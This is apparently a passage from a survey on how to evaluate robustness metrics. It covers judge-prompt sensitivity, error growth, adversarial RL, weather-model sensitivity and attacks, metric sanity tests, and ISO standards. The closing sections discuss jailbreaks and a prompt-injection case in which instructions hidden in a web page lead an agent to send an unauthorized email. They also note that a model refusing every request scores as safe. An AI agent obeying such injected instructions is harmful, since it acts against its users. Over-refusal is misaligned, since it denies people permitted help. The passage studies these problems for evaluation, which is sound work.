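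Changing the judge usually made little difference in that study. The average rank correlation on ARC-Challenge was 0.95 with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge and 0.96 with GPT-4o-mini. The exception was Gemini's measured sensitivity. The spread of its answers was four times as large when Gemini judged them (0.020) as when GPT-4o-mini judged them (0.005).

The judge's verdicts can also depend on the wording of its own prompt. *JudgeSense* (2026) tests this with 880 items, each judged under two equivalent instructions with different wording. It points out that a judge can agree well with people on average while changing its verdict on individual items. A judge's verdict can also change when the prompt is identical, so this test needs a same-input baseline too.

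*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) adds typos, line breaks and synonyms to a judge's prompt. It treats a prompt with larger changes, such as reordered scoring criteria, as a new measuring instrument that needs its own reliability test. By that standard, Hua and colleagues' human check supports the judge prompts they used, but not every prompt for scoring answers.

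*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) classifies 50 judge prompts along six dimensions, such as whether they begin "You are an expert evaluator" or "Act as a judge", and examines how these features relate to agreement between models scoring the same items. Agreement is easier to measure than accuracy, but it can't reveal mistakes that all the judges share.

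## What happens when each output feeds into the next input?

Each token a language model generates becomes part of its input for the next one. A weather model starts each forecast step from its own previous forecast, and a robot's movements change what its camera records next. In such systems, a small deviation can grow or fade over many steps, so the sensitivity of a single step does not reliably predict how much the final result will change.

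### Growth over many steps

Suppose each step multiplies a deviation d by 1.1:

dₜ₊₁ = 1.1 · dₜ

If each step multiplies a deviation by 1.1, the deviation grows to 1.1⁵⁰ ≈ 117 times its original size after 50 steps. With a factor of 0.9, it shrinks to about 0.005 of its original size. Similar one-step scores of 0.9 and 1.1 therefore lead to final deviations that differ by a factor of almost 23,000. If the model also makes a new error e at every step, and each error then grows by a factor of 1.1 per step, the errors add up to about 1,164e after 50 steps.

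The factor can also rise along the way. In behavioural cloning, a policy (the rule an agent uses to choose its actions) learns by imitating an expert. Anderson and colleagues point out that the imitation is only approximate, so the policy has to act in situations unlike those in its training data. Its errors may be larger there, which takes it even further from familiar situations.

One-step sensitivity can also overestimate how much a deviation grows. Suppose a model tracks two numbers, and at each step the new first number is twice the old second one, while the new second number is 0.4 times the old first one. A single step can double a deviation, but two steps always multiply it by 0.8. After 50 steps the deviation is about 0.004 times its original size, although multiplying the one-step sensitivities gives an upper limit of 2⁵⁰ times its original size, about a million billion.

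The surrounding system can stop a deviation from growing. The table starts with a deviation of 0.01 and the factor of 1.1.

| Method | Example | Deviation over 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | Grows to 1.17 |
| Clipping | Outputs must stay between −0.25 and 0.25 | Never exceeds 0.5 |
| Feedback control | A controller removes 20% of the deviation before each step | Shrinks to 0.00002 |
| Correction | A new measurement resets the deviation to 0.01 every 10 steps | Never exceeds 0.026 |

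Clipping limits the error but doesn't remove it, and it can make a sensitivity score misleading, as flat regions did with CLEVER. Feedback control needs fresh measurements and depends on the sensor's accuracy. With a constant sensor error of 0.1, the controller in the table would settle at a deviation of about 0.18. Testing the model alone would miss all these effects, so a tester should perturb the whole loop.

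### Agents that earn rewards

The natural measure of an agent's success is its total reward over an episode, such as one game or one journey. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) defines a state-adversarial Markov decision process to study how false observations affect this total.

An ordinary Markov decision process has states, actions, rewards R, probabilities p of moving from one state to another, and a discount γ that makes later rewards count less. The state-adversarial version adds an adversary ν and a set B(s) of the false observations it may use in state s. The agent sees ν(s) and chooses its action accordingly, but the environment moves on from the true state s. The expected discounted reward from s is therefore

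V(s) = Σₐ π(a | ν(s)) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) · [ R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ]

where π is the policy. Only the ν(s) inside the policy differs from the usual formula. The lowest V(s) that any allowed adversary can cause is a robustness metric in units of reward.

A small game shows how this differs from counting changed actions. An agent is either on a path or at the edge of a cliff. On the path, going forward leads to the edge and going back keeps the agent on the path. Either move earns 1 point. At the edge, going back leads to the path and earns 1 point, but going forward earns nothing and ends the game. The agent's policy is to go forward on the path and back at the edge. It starts on the path, and the discount factor is 0.9.

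| What the adversary shows | Changed actions | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| The truth | None | 10 |
| "Edge" whenever the agent is on the path | All | 10 |
| "Path" whenever the agent is at the edge | One | 1 |

An agent that always goes back would also earn 10, whatever false observations it received. If only forward moves earned points, it would earn nothing. Its reward would then show the problem with ignoring observations, but it would still score as perfectly stable on a count of changed actions.

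An agent can keep its action stable and still lose the game if the environment itself changes, for example by continuing forward after a rockfall has made the path ahead deadly. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) distinguishes perturbed observations from robust Markov decision processes, which consider the worst case for the environment's behaviour. Papers use "robust reinforcement learning" for both, but a score for one doesn't measure the other.

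### Policy smoothing

*Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extends randomized smoothing to agents. The agent acts on observations with added Gaussian noise, and the certificate is a lower bound on the probability that the agent reaches a given total reward under attack, even if its individual actions change.

The classifier proof doesn't carry over directly to agents. Someone attacking a classifier chooses the perturbation before the noise is drawn, so the noisy images around the altered input follow the same Gaussian distribution as those around the original, shifted by a fixed amount. Someone attacking an agent can see the effect of the noise at step 1 before choosing the perturbation for step 2. For example, they might push the second observation up if the first noise value was positive and down if it was negative. The two halves of the joint distribution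 over both steps then move in opposite directions, so the result is not a Gaussian shifted by a fixed amount.

To repair this, the paper first shows that an adversary gains nothing by acting at random, because some fixed sequence of its random choices must be at least as harmful as the average. It then proves an adaptive version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma. The original lemma is about distinguishing two distributions, and the classifier certificate is based on it.

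A shorter argument for two steps shows why adapting doesn't help the attacker. Suppose the perturbations δ₁ and δ₂ have a joint limit, ‖δ₁‖² + ‖δ₂‖² ≤ B². After using δ₁, the attacker has at most b = √(B² − ‖δ₁‖²) left. Let p(z₁) be the agent's chance of success after the noisy first observation z₁ if no further attack follows. Only one step remains, so the classifier result applies, and the attack can't lower this chance below

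Φ( Φ⁻¹(p(z₁)) − b/σ )

Now replace the second step with a single Gaussian number w with standard deviation σ, and count a success whenever w is at most σΦ⁻¹(p(z₁)). Adding b to w lowers the chance of success to exactly the same limit. The attack then consists of two shifts, δ₁ and b, that don't depend on the noise and have a combined length of B. The classifier result therefore applies to z₁ and w together. Working backwards from the last step in this way covers longer episodes, and a success probability of p without an attack becomes at least

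Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ )

With σ = 0.5 and B = 0.5, an agent might have these guarantees:

| Total reward of at least | Probability without attack | Guaranteed probability under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | 74% |
| 150 | 80% | 44% |
| 200 | 50% | 16% |

If the only possible totals are 0, 100, 150 and 200, the average reward is 160 without an attack and at least 104 with one.

However, the limit B covers the whole episode. Over 100 steps, B = 0.5 allows a perturbation of 0.05 at every step. Over 400 steps, perturbations of the same size need B = 1, and the 74% guarantee falls to 36%.

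### Weather models that are too stable

A weather model can be wrong because deviations grow too slowly, since a faithful model has to reproduce the atmosphere's sensitivity to tiny differences. These differences grow quickly in storms and heavy rain, spread outwards and eventually alter weather patterns across the globe. Meteorologists call this the butterfly effect, and the conventional view is that it limits forecasts to about two weeks.

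*Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2023) compares Pangu-Weather, a neural network trained on 39 years of past weather, with ICON, a model that solves the physical equations of the atmosphere. Each model made five forecasts from slightly different versions of the weather on 26 June 2021. In one experiment, the differences matched the current uncertainty about the state of the atmosphere. In another, they were a thousandth of that size.

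When the forecasts started with normal-sized differences, the two models behaved fairly similarly. Over three days, the variance of Pangu's high-altitude winds across the five forecasts grew by a factor of 2.3, ending at about half of ICON's. When the forecasts started with tiny differences, Pangu's variance grew by a factor of only 3.1, while ICON's grew rapidly within hours. After three days, Pangu's variance was too small by a factor of about 100,000. Variance is a squared quantity, so the wind differences were about 300 times too small, and Pangu would score as about 300 times more robust than ICON on a sensitivity metric.

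An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem, since the three-day wind forecasts had nearly the same errors in all the experiments. Selz and Craig attribute the slow growth to the training data. The reconstructions of past weather used for training contain errors far larger than the tiny differences in the sensitivity test, so a network can't learn from them how such differences grow.

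### Fast growth for the wrong reason

In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2026) repeated the test with five newer models. They tested for six features of the butterfly effect, including fast early growth, growth concentrated in areas of rain, and a limit to predictability. To find the limit, they shrank the initial differences in stages and checked whether the useful length of the forecast levelled off. No AI model reproduced all six features consistently.

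| Model | Fast early growth | Concentrated in rain | Limit to predictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICON | Yes | Yes | 12–13 days |
| Pangu, Aurora | No | No | None |
| GraphCast | Yes, but weaker on a CPU | No | About 15 days (17 on a CPU) |
| NeuralGCM | Yes, but not on a CPU | No | About 17 days (none on a CPU) |
| FourCastNet | Weak, and absent on a CPU | No | Unclear (none on a CPU) |
| GenCast | Weak | No | Unclear |

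A model's physics shouldn't depend on the type of processor. Selz and Craig conclude that the fast growth came from numerical noise, probably because the models use less precise arithmetic on graphics processors (GPUs). The rounding errors can be larger than the tiny differences under test, and a GPU can give different results for identical inputs. Testers therefore need the same-input baseline here too. A score based only on growth rate would have favored GraphCast, because numerical noise brought its rate closest to ICON's.

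They found no sign that the missing butterfly effect harms everyday forecasts, which start from much larger uncertainties. From about the second day, the differences in all the models grew roughly as fast as ICON's. Rare situations, such as heavy storms over a continent, may be exceptions.

### Is the missing growth a fault?

Vonich and Hakim (2025) defend the more stable models in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*. They used GraphCast's gradients to adjust the starting conditions of 732 forecasts for 2020 until the forecasts matched the weather that followed. This reduced errors at ten days by 86% on average. In a subset of 61 forecasts optimized over 32 days, some skill remained until day 33. They argue that small-scale errors may have only a weak effect on large-scale weather, in which case a model isn't necessarily deficient if those errors don't grow rapidly.

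They also started pairs of GraphCast forecasts from slightly different states, and after an initial decline the differences doubled about once a day. That is a factor of only 1.19 for each six-hour step, but about 1,000 over ten days. The initial differences were about a quarter of the usual error in estimates of the atmosphere's state. In ICON, growth speeds up only when the differences fall below about a tenth of the current uncertainty, so this experiment probably didn't reach the range in dispute.

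The optimized starting conditions may also compensate for GraphCast's own errors. They reduced Pangu's day-four error by only 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) found that adjusting GraphCast's weights instead of the starting conditions improved its forecasts by a similar amount. Vonich and Hakim then adjusted both, but accepted changes to the starting conditions only if these also improved Pangu's forecasts. This narrowed the gap between the two models' average error reductions from 64% to 10%. A close match to later weather therefore doesn't prove that the starting conditions were more accurate or that the real atmosphere is as predictable as GraphCast.

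The search also resembles an adversarial attack. Vonich and Hakim reply that attacks increase the loss while their method reduces it, but this is a weak defence because targeted attacks also minimize a loss. Their better defence is that the average adjustment forms a coherent pattern, a stronger tropical circulation. This fits independent evidence that the reconstructed weather data underestimate that circulation.

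### Falsified observations

In *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025) used a similar search to attack GenCast. They looked for changes to the input that would make it forecast extreme weather two days ahead at 100 populated places. They limited the standard deviation of these changes to 0.25% of the standard deviation of the normal error in short-range forecasts, which they considered a cautious estimate of what someone controlling one satellite could do.

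At that limit, the attack raised the forecasts by an average of 30.7 metres per second for wind, 24.6 °C for temperature and 221 mm for rain over 12 hours. On average, less than half the permitted change was enough to push a forecast past the threshold for an extreme event. The attack could also hide real disasters. It removed Cyclone Amphan's rain from the forecast for the target area and moved Hurricane Katrina's predicted landfall away from New Orleans. A statistical test that assumed perfect knowledge of the normal errors would have detected only about 3% of the wind and temperature attacks and 0.2% of the rain attacks.

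The attack requires access to the model's weights, and it alters the combined weather map instead of the raw satellite data. Forecasters also update their forecasts as new observations arrive, so an attacker would have to keep falsifying data until people acted on the forecast. Imgrund and colleagues suggest checking extreme forecasts against a physics-based model, but this wouldn't catch an attack that hides a storm, because the forecast wouldn't look extreme enough to be checked.

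### Separating correct from excessive sensitivity

A successful attack of this kind does not by itself show that the model is too sensitive, because false observations can mislead even a perfect model. To judge whether it is, the tester also needs to know how the true system would develop from the altered state.

Let Δ_F be the change that a perturbation causes in the model's forecast after a given number of steps, and let Δ_T be the change that the same perturbation would cause in the true system. The ratio ‖Δ_F‖/‖Δ_T‖ is below 1 if the model is too stable and above 1 if it is too sensitive.

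| Model's factor per day | Growth over 10 days | Ratio to the true growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 6.2 | 0.006 |
| 2 | 1,024 | 1 |
| 2.2 | 2,656 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 59,049 | 58 |

A ratio of 1 isn't enough, though, because numerical noise can produce the right amount of growth in the wrong places. The size of Δ_F − Δ_T, the change in the model's error, detects this.

The result for one perturbation may not hold for another. GenCast amplified tiny random differences much less than ICON did, but tiny changes chosen by an attacker made it forecast hurricane-force winds. The same model could be too stable under most perturbations and too sensitive to a few. A tester could check whether the false storms reflect real atmospheric sensitivity by starting ICON from the same falsified weather map. If ICON also produced the storms, the sensitivity would probably be physical; if not, it would more likely be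 a flaw in GenCast.

Nobody can rerun the real atmosphere with a small change, so testers have to use a physics-based model instead, and how much the change grows depends on that model's resolution. In the 2023 test, ICON with a 20 km grid ended up with about a quarter of the variance it had with a 2.5 km grid. The comparison also works only until the differences are as large as those between two unrelated weather states. They then stop growing, and a tester can only check whether the model still produces realistic weather with the right frequencies.

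## How can a metric be checked before it is used on a new task?

A tester can try a robustness metric on models and inputs whose correct ranking is already known. If the metric gets that ranking wrong, the tester has no reason to trust it on harder cases. Five tests cover most of the failures described in the earlier sections.

| Test | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| A constant model must not score best | Metrics that reward a model for ignoring its input |
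| A random model must score badly | Metrics that miss instability or hide it behind a large error |
| A change of units must not reorder the models | Metrics that depend on an arbitrary scale |
| A correct response to a changed answer must not count as a failure | Metrics that penalize every output change |
| Scores must agree with judgements of harm | Metrics that count the wrong changes |

### Constant and random models

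Suppose the true function is 3x and the input moves from 2 to 2.5. A useful model, 3.2x − 0.3, is wrong by 0.1 before the move and by 0.2 after it. A constant model always outputs 0, and a random model outputs a new random number between 0 and 10 on every run. The table compares three possible metrics, using averages for the random model. Lower is better for all three metrics.

| Metric | Useful model | Constant model | Random model |
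|---|---|---|---|
| Output change | 1.6 | 0 | 3.3 |
| Error after the move, divided by error before it | 2 | 1.25 | 1.2 |
| Error after the move | 0.2 | 7.5 | 3.1 |

Output change passes the random test but fails the constant one. The error ratio ranks the random model first because that model's error is already large before the move. The plain error after the move passes both tests, but it depends on accuracy as well as robustness, so a tester should also report the error before the move.

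Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *Meta-Evaluating Stability Measures*, ran a random test on two metrics for the stability of explanations. An explanation here is a map showing how much each pixel contributed to a model's output. Yeh and colleagues had proposed the metrics in 2019. The tester draws random inputs x′ within a distance ε of x, computes the explanation e for each, and takes either the largest or the average change:

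Max-Sensitivity = max ‖e(x′) − e(x)‖

Avg-Sensitivity = average of ‖e(x′) − e(x)‖

A score of zero means that the explanation didn't change.

For their Perfect Explanation Test, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues trained a decision tree on synthetic pictures of squares, crosses and circles. The tree predicted a number between 0 and 1 that depended on how many of each shape the picture contained, with an average error of 0.033. A decision tree checks one pixel at a time, so anyone can see which pixels led to a prediction. The explanation weighted each of these pixels by how much checking it helped to sort the training examples. Both metrics gave the expected score, 0.000.

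The Random Output Test replaced the explanations with Gaussian noise and the predictions with random numbers between 0 and 1. The expected score was 1.0, but Max-Sensitivity was 0.011 and Avg-Sensitivity was 0.010. Both metrics were judged unreliable because they rate pure noise as almost perfectly stable.

The paper suggests that a filter hides the instability by keeping only the samples whose prediction stays close to the original one. This is doubtful, because the paper's formulas select samples by the distance between inputs, not by the change in prediction. Filtering by prediction shouldn't hide the instability anyway, because the remaining noise maps are as random as the removed ones. Under the formulas, two independent noise maps of only 100 pixels are about 14 apart, more than 1,000 times the reported scores. The software may have divided the distances by a large number. That would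 also explain why the maximum and the average are so close, since distances between large noise maps hardly vary.

The expected score of 1.0 is questionable too, because neither formula has an upper limit. But the experiment shows that a score of 0.01 is not evidence of stability in this set-up, since noise can get the same score. The formula doesn't provide a reference point for judging scores, so the tester can use a random baseline as one.

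The Perfect Explanation Test is easier to pass than it looks, because an explanation that highlighted the same pixels for every picture would also score zero. Exact explanations can also be unstable, since a small change to a picture can send the picture down a different branch of the tree. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can only eliminate faulty metrics. A metric that passes in these simple cases may still fail in real ones.

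### Several outputs with different units

When models have a single output, a change of units multiplies all their slopes by the same factor, so their ranking stays the same. With several outputs, a change of units can change the ranking. This can happen, for example, when two models estimate a robot's position and heading, and a tester combines the changes in both outputs into one L2 distance.

| | Position change | Heading change | Combined, using degrees | Combined, using radians |
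|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 m | 1° | 2.24 | 2.00 |
| Model B | 1 m | 2.5° | 2.69 | 1.00 |

Model A looks more stable than model B when angles are measured in degrees, but less stable when they are measured in radians. Dividing each change by its own tolerance removes this dependence on units. With tolerances of 1.5 metres and 5°, model A exceeds the position limit and model B stays within both limits. For a classifier, the test equivalent to changing units is to double all the class scores, as in the earlier linear example.

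### When the correct answer changes

A tester can check whether a metric penalizes correct changes by scoring the reference answers in place of a model's outputs. If the reference answers lose points, the metric counts some correct responses as failures. Alternatively, the tester can use only input edits that leave the correct answer the same, but finding them takes knowledge of the task.

Ackerman, Ibraheem and colleagues (2025) took the second approach in *Evaluating perturbation robustness of generative systems that use COBOL code inputs*. They tested a system that uses a language model to translate code into Java from COBOL, an old programming language that still runs many systems in finance, insurance and government. They created a test set of 210 blocks of code by changing spacing, line breaks, comments, capital letters and variable names in 22 blocks from nine programs.

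All these edits preserve what the code does, but some would not in another language. A COBOL programmer can indent a line by 7 to 10 spaces without changing its meaning, whereas in Python indentation determines which lines belong together. The editing software can also introduce other changes. Converting COBOL between its two layouts can move line breaks, so Ackerman and colleagues avoided the conversion where they could.

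In one study of COBOL-to-Java translation, researchers applied 12 yes-or-no checks to each translation, such as whether the Java compiles, whether it reads and writes the same variables as the COBOL, and whether a model judge gives it at least 5 out of 7. They used these checks because requiring the Java translations to be identical would be too strict. Their score, the share of a block's edited versions for which at least one check gives a different result from the original, averaged about 29% over the blocks. Replacing variable names with meaningless ones had the largest effect.

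Ackerman and colleagues warn that a check whose result changes very often may be too superficial. The number of characters, for example, changes almost whenever the text does, even if only a comment differs. Frequent changes can also mean that the system is unstable, and the frequency alone doesn't show which explanation is correct.

The score also rises with the number of checks. If 12 independent checks each changed for 2.8% of the edits, at least one would change for 29% of them. The real checks aren't independent, but the 29% still can't be compared with a score from a study that uses different checks.

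The score counts improvements as failures too. One edit, involving the period and line break at the end of a sentence, often changed whether the Java translation could be parsed. In most of these cases, the original translation couldn't be parsed and the new one could. Ackerman and colleagues still count this as instability, which is reasonable if the aim is to detect any change, but the score doesn't measure harm. They also note that parsable code can be completely wrong.

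The score also fails the constant test, because a translator that always returned an empty file would get the same results on every check and a perfect score of 0%. Reporting how many checks pass, and counting improvements and declines separately, would solve both problems.

### Agreement with judgements of harm

A metric can pass the other tests and still measure something unimportant. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) points out that the harm an attacker can do depends on the application and the attacker. Therefore, no general formula can determine which output changes matter.

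A tester can collect pairs of outputs from before and after a perturbation, covering the metric's whole range of scores. People who know the task can then rate the harm without seeing the scores. Michel and colleagues similarly compared automatic translation measures with human ratings. If the output feeds into a decision, the tester can check the outcome instead, for example whether a car still brakes in time.

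When harmful changes are rare, a metric can match human judgments on most changes and still miss the harmful ones. If 5 of 100 changes are harmful, a metric that labels every change harmless matches human judgments 95% of the time but misses all five. The tester should therefore report the share of harmful changes that the metric detects, along with overall agreement.

### What catalogues and standards offer

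Regulators, auditors and buyers may choose a metric from a public catalogue or a standard instead of designing their own. They then need to know which outputs it suits and whether anyone has tested it on those outputs.

*Robustness Metrics*, an entry in the OECD's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, describes a software library that measures how stable a classifier's predictions and probabilities are when its input changes in natural ways. According to the entry, the library isn't limited to vision models, and "any mapping from input -> logits will do". Logits are the raw scores for each class, so the input can be text or sound, but the output must be a set of class scores. This excludes a model that forecasts temperature, an image-generating diffusion model, and a chatbot whose provider returns only text. The OECD says it does not vet or endorse entries, so a listing doesn't show that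 a metric has passed any test.

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC cover more kinds of output in their 24029 series on neural network robustness. Part 1, a background report (ISO/IEC, 2021), distinguishes regression, classification and other tasks. The European edition, CEN-CENELEC's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24029-1:2023* (2023), lists separate performance measures for classification and for interpolation, its term for predicting numbers.

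Part 2 of ISO/IEC (2023), which covers mathematical proofs of robustness, defines a stability criterion for each kind of task. For a classifier, the decision must stay the same for every input in a chosen domain. For regression, the criterion is whether the output "remains stable", so the tester still has to choose a tolerance. ISO/IEC recommends the criterion where the expected answer is "known to be similar" across the domain, which is close to the truth-proximity condition of Diochnos and colleagues. Comparing models fairly also requires using the same task, domain and objective for each.

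Part 2 advises against using stability to assess chaotic systems but allows it for comparing networks on them. Such comparisons can still mislead. A stability score would rank Pangu-Weather above ICON because Pangu-Weather fails to reproduce the butterfly effect.

Part 2 also appears to contain an editing mistake. According to a note in the published edition, a more sensitive network is less likely to change its output when the change to the input is informative. In the draft that ISO/IEC circulated in 2022, sensitivity meant the opposite, that the network responds to informative changes.

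Part 3 covers statistical methods and was still a draft in June 2026, when ISO/IEC listed the vote on it as closed. The draft (ISO/IEC, 2025) requires testers to choose a performance measure that suits the task, measure how far performance drops under perturbation, and set the acceptable drop in advance. For agents, it also has a category called reachability, which concerns whether a sequence of actions can lead to a given set of states. One of the draft's examples allows for a change in the correct answer. Adding a positive phrase to a text should make a sentiment classifier more confident that the text is positive, or at least not much less confident.

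Several other methods in the draft fail the constant test when used alone:

- Low entropy, meaning confident predictions, counts as a sign of robustness. A model that always predicts the same class with certainty has an entropy of zero.
- Monte Carlo dropout switches off random parts of the network and treats a low variance in the predictions as robustness. A constant output has no variance.
- Curvature analysis treats a simpler set of outputs as more robust, and the simplest possible set is a single point.

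The draft defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance, so a tester following it would also check that the level is good enough. It describes a method similar to CLEVER and recommends it only for comparing models. That restriction is sensible, but comparisons can still be misleading, as CLEVER's was for networks with and without bounded ReLU.

### When people can't agree on what counts as a failure

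All these tests work only if someone can recognize a failure. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that this is often not possible for language models, and that adversarial problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate. An attack on an image classifier succeeds if a small perturbation produces the wrong label, but a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get past a model's safeguards) succeeds if the answer is "harmful", which has no formal definition.

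Jailbreaks also have no natural limit on perturbation size. A limit makes sense for images because a large enough change, such as replacing a cat with a dog, should change the label. But no prompt should get a model to give instructions for building explosives, so the attacker can write anything. The size of the smallest successful perturbation therefore has no clear meaning as a robustness metric.

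Accuracy under attack is also less reliable for text. Gradient-based attacks on images find worse cases than people do, but Rando and colleagues report that people still find stronger attacks on language models than automated methods do. A score based only on an automated attack may therefore overstate robustness. Other researchers also can't repeat the test if the provider updates the model without announcing it.

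Evaluations often use a language model to judge harm. Some judges count every answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless. A defence that filters outputs with a model similar to the judge can get a nearly perfect score and still let through the harmful answers that the judge also misses. Human ratings don't fully solve this, since most people can't tell whether instructions for a bomb would work. A model that refuses every request also looks perfectly safe, which is another case of the constant-model problem.

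Rando and colleagues discuss four objections to their own view:

- Researchers are finally studying real security problems instead of simplified ones. They accept that this may explain the added difficulty, but recommend narrower, formally defined problems for scientific work.
- Preventing jailbreaks may be easier than classifying images correctly, because some outputs are never acceptable. They reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions.
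- Several layers of defence may make failures rare enough. They agree that this protects users but argue that complex, secret systems are hard to test rigorously.
- Newer models are harder to attack. They reply that this mostly reflects fewer ordinary failures, while determined attackers still succeed.

The last reply is strongest where one success can do great harm. For everyday misuse, a lower failure rate is an improvement even if the worst case stays the same, so a tester should report both the failure rate and the worst case.

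Some attacks on language models have a clear measure of success. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page. If the instructions tell the agent to send an unauthorized email, the tester can check whether the agent sent it, without a judge. An agent that does nothing would pass this test, so the tester also has to count how many legitimate tasks the agent completes.
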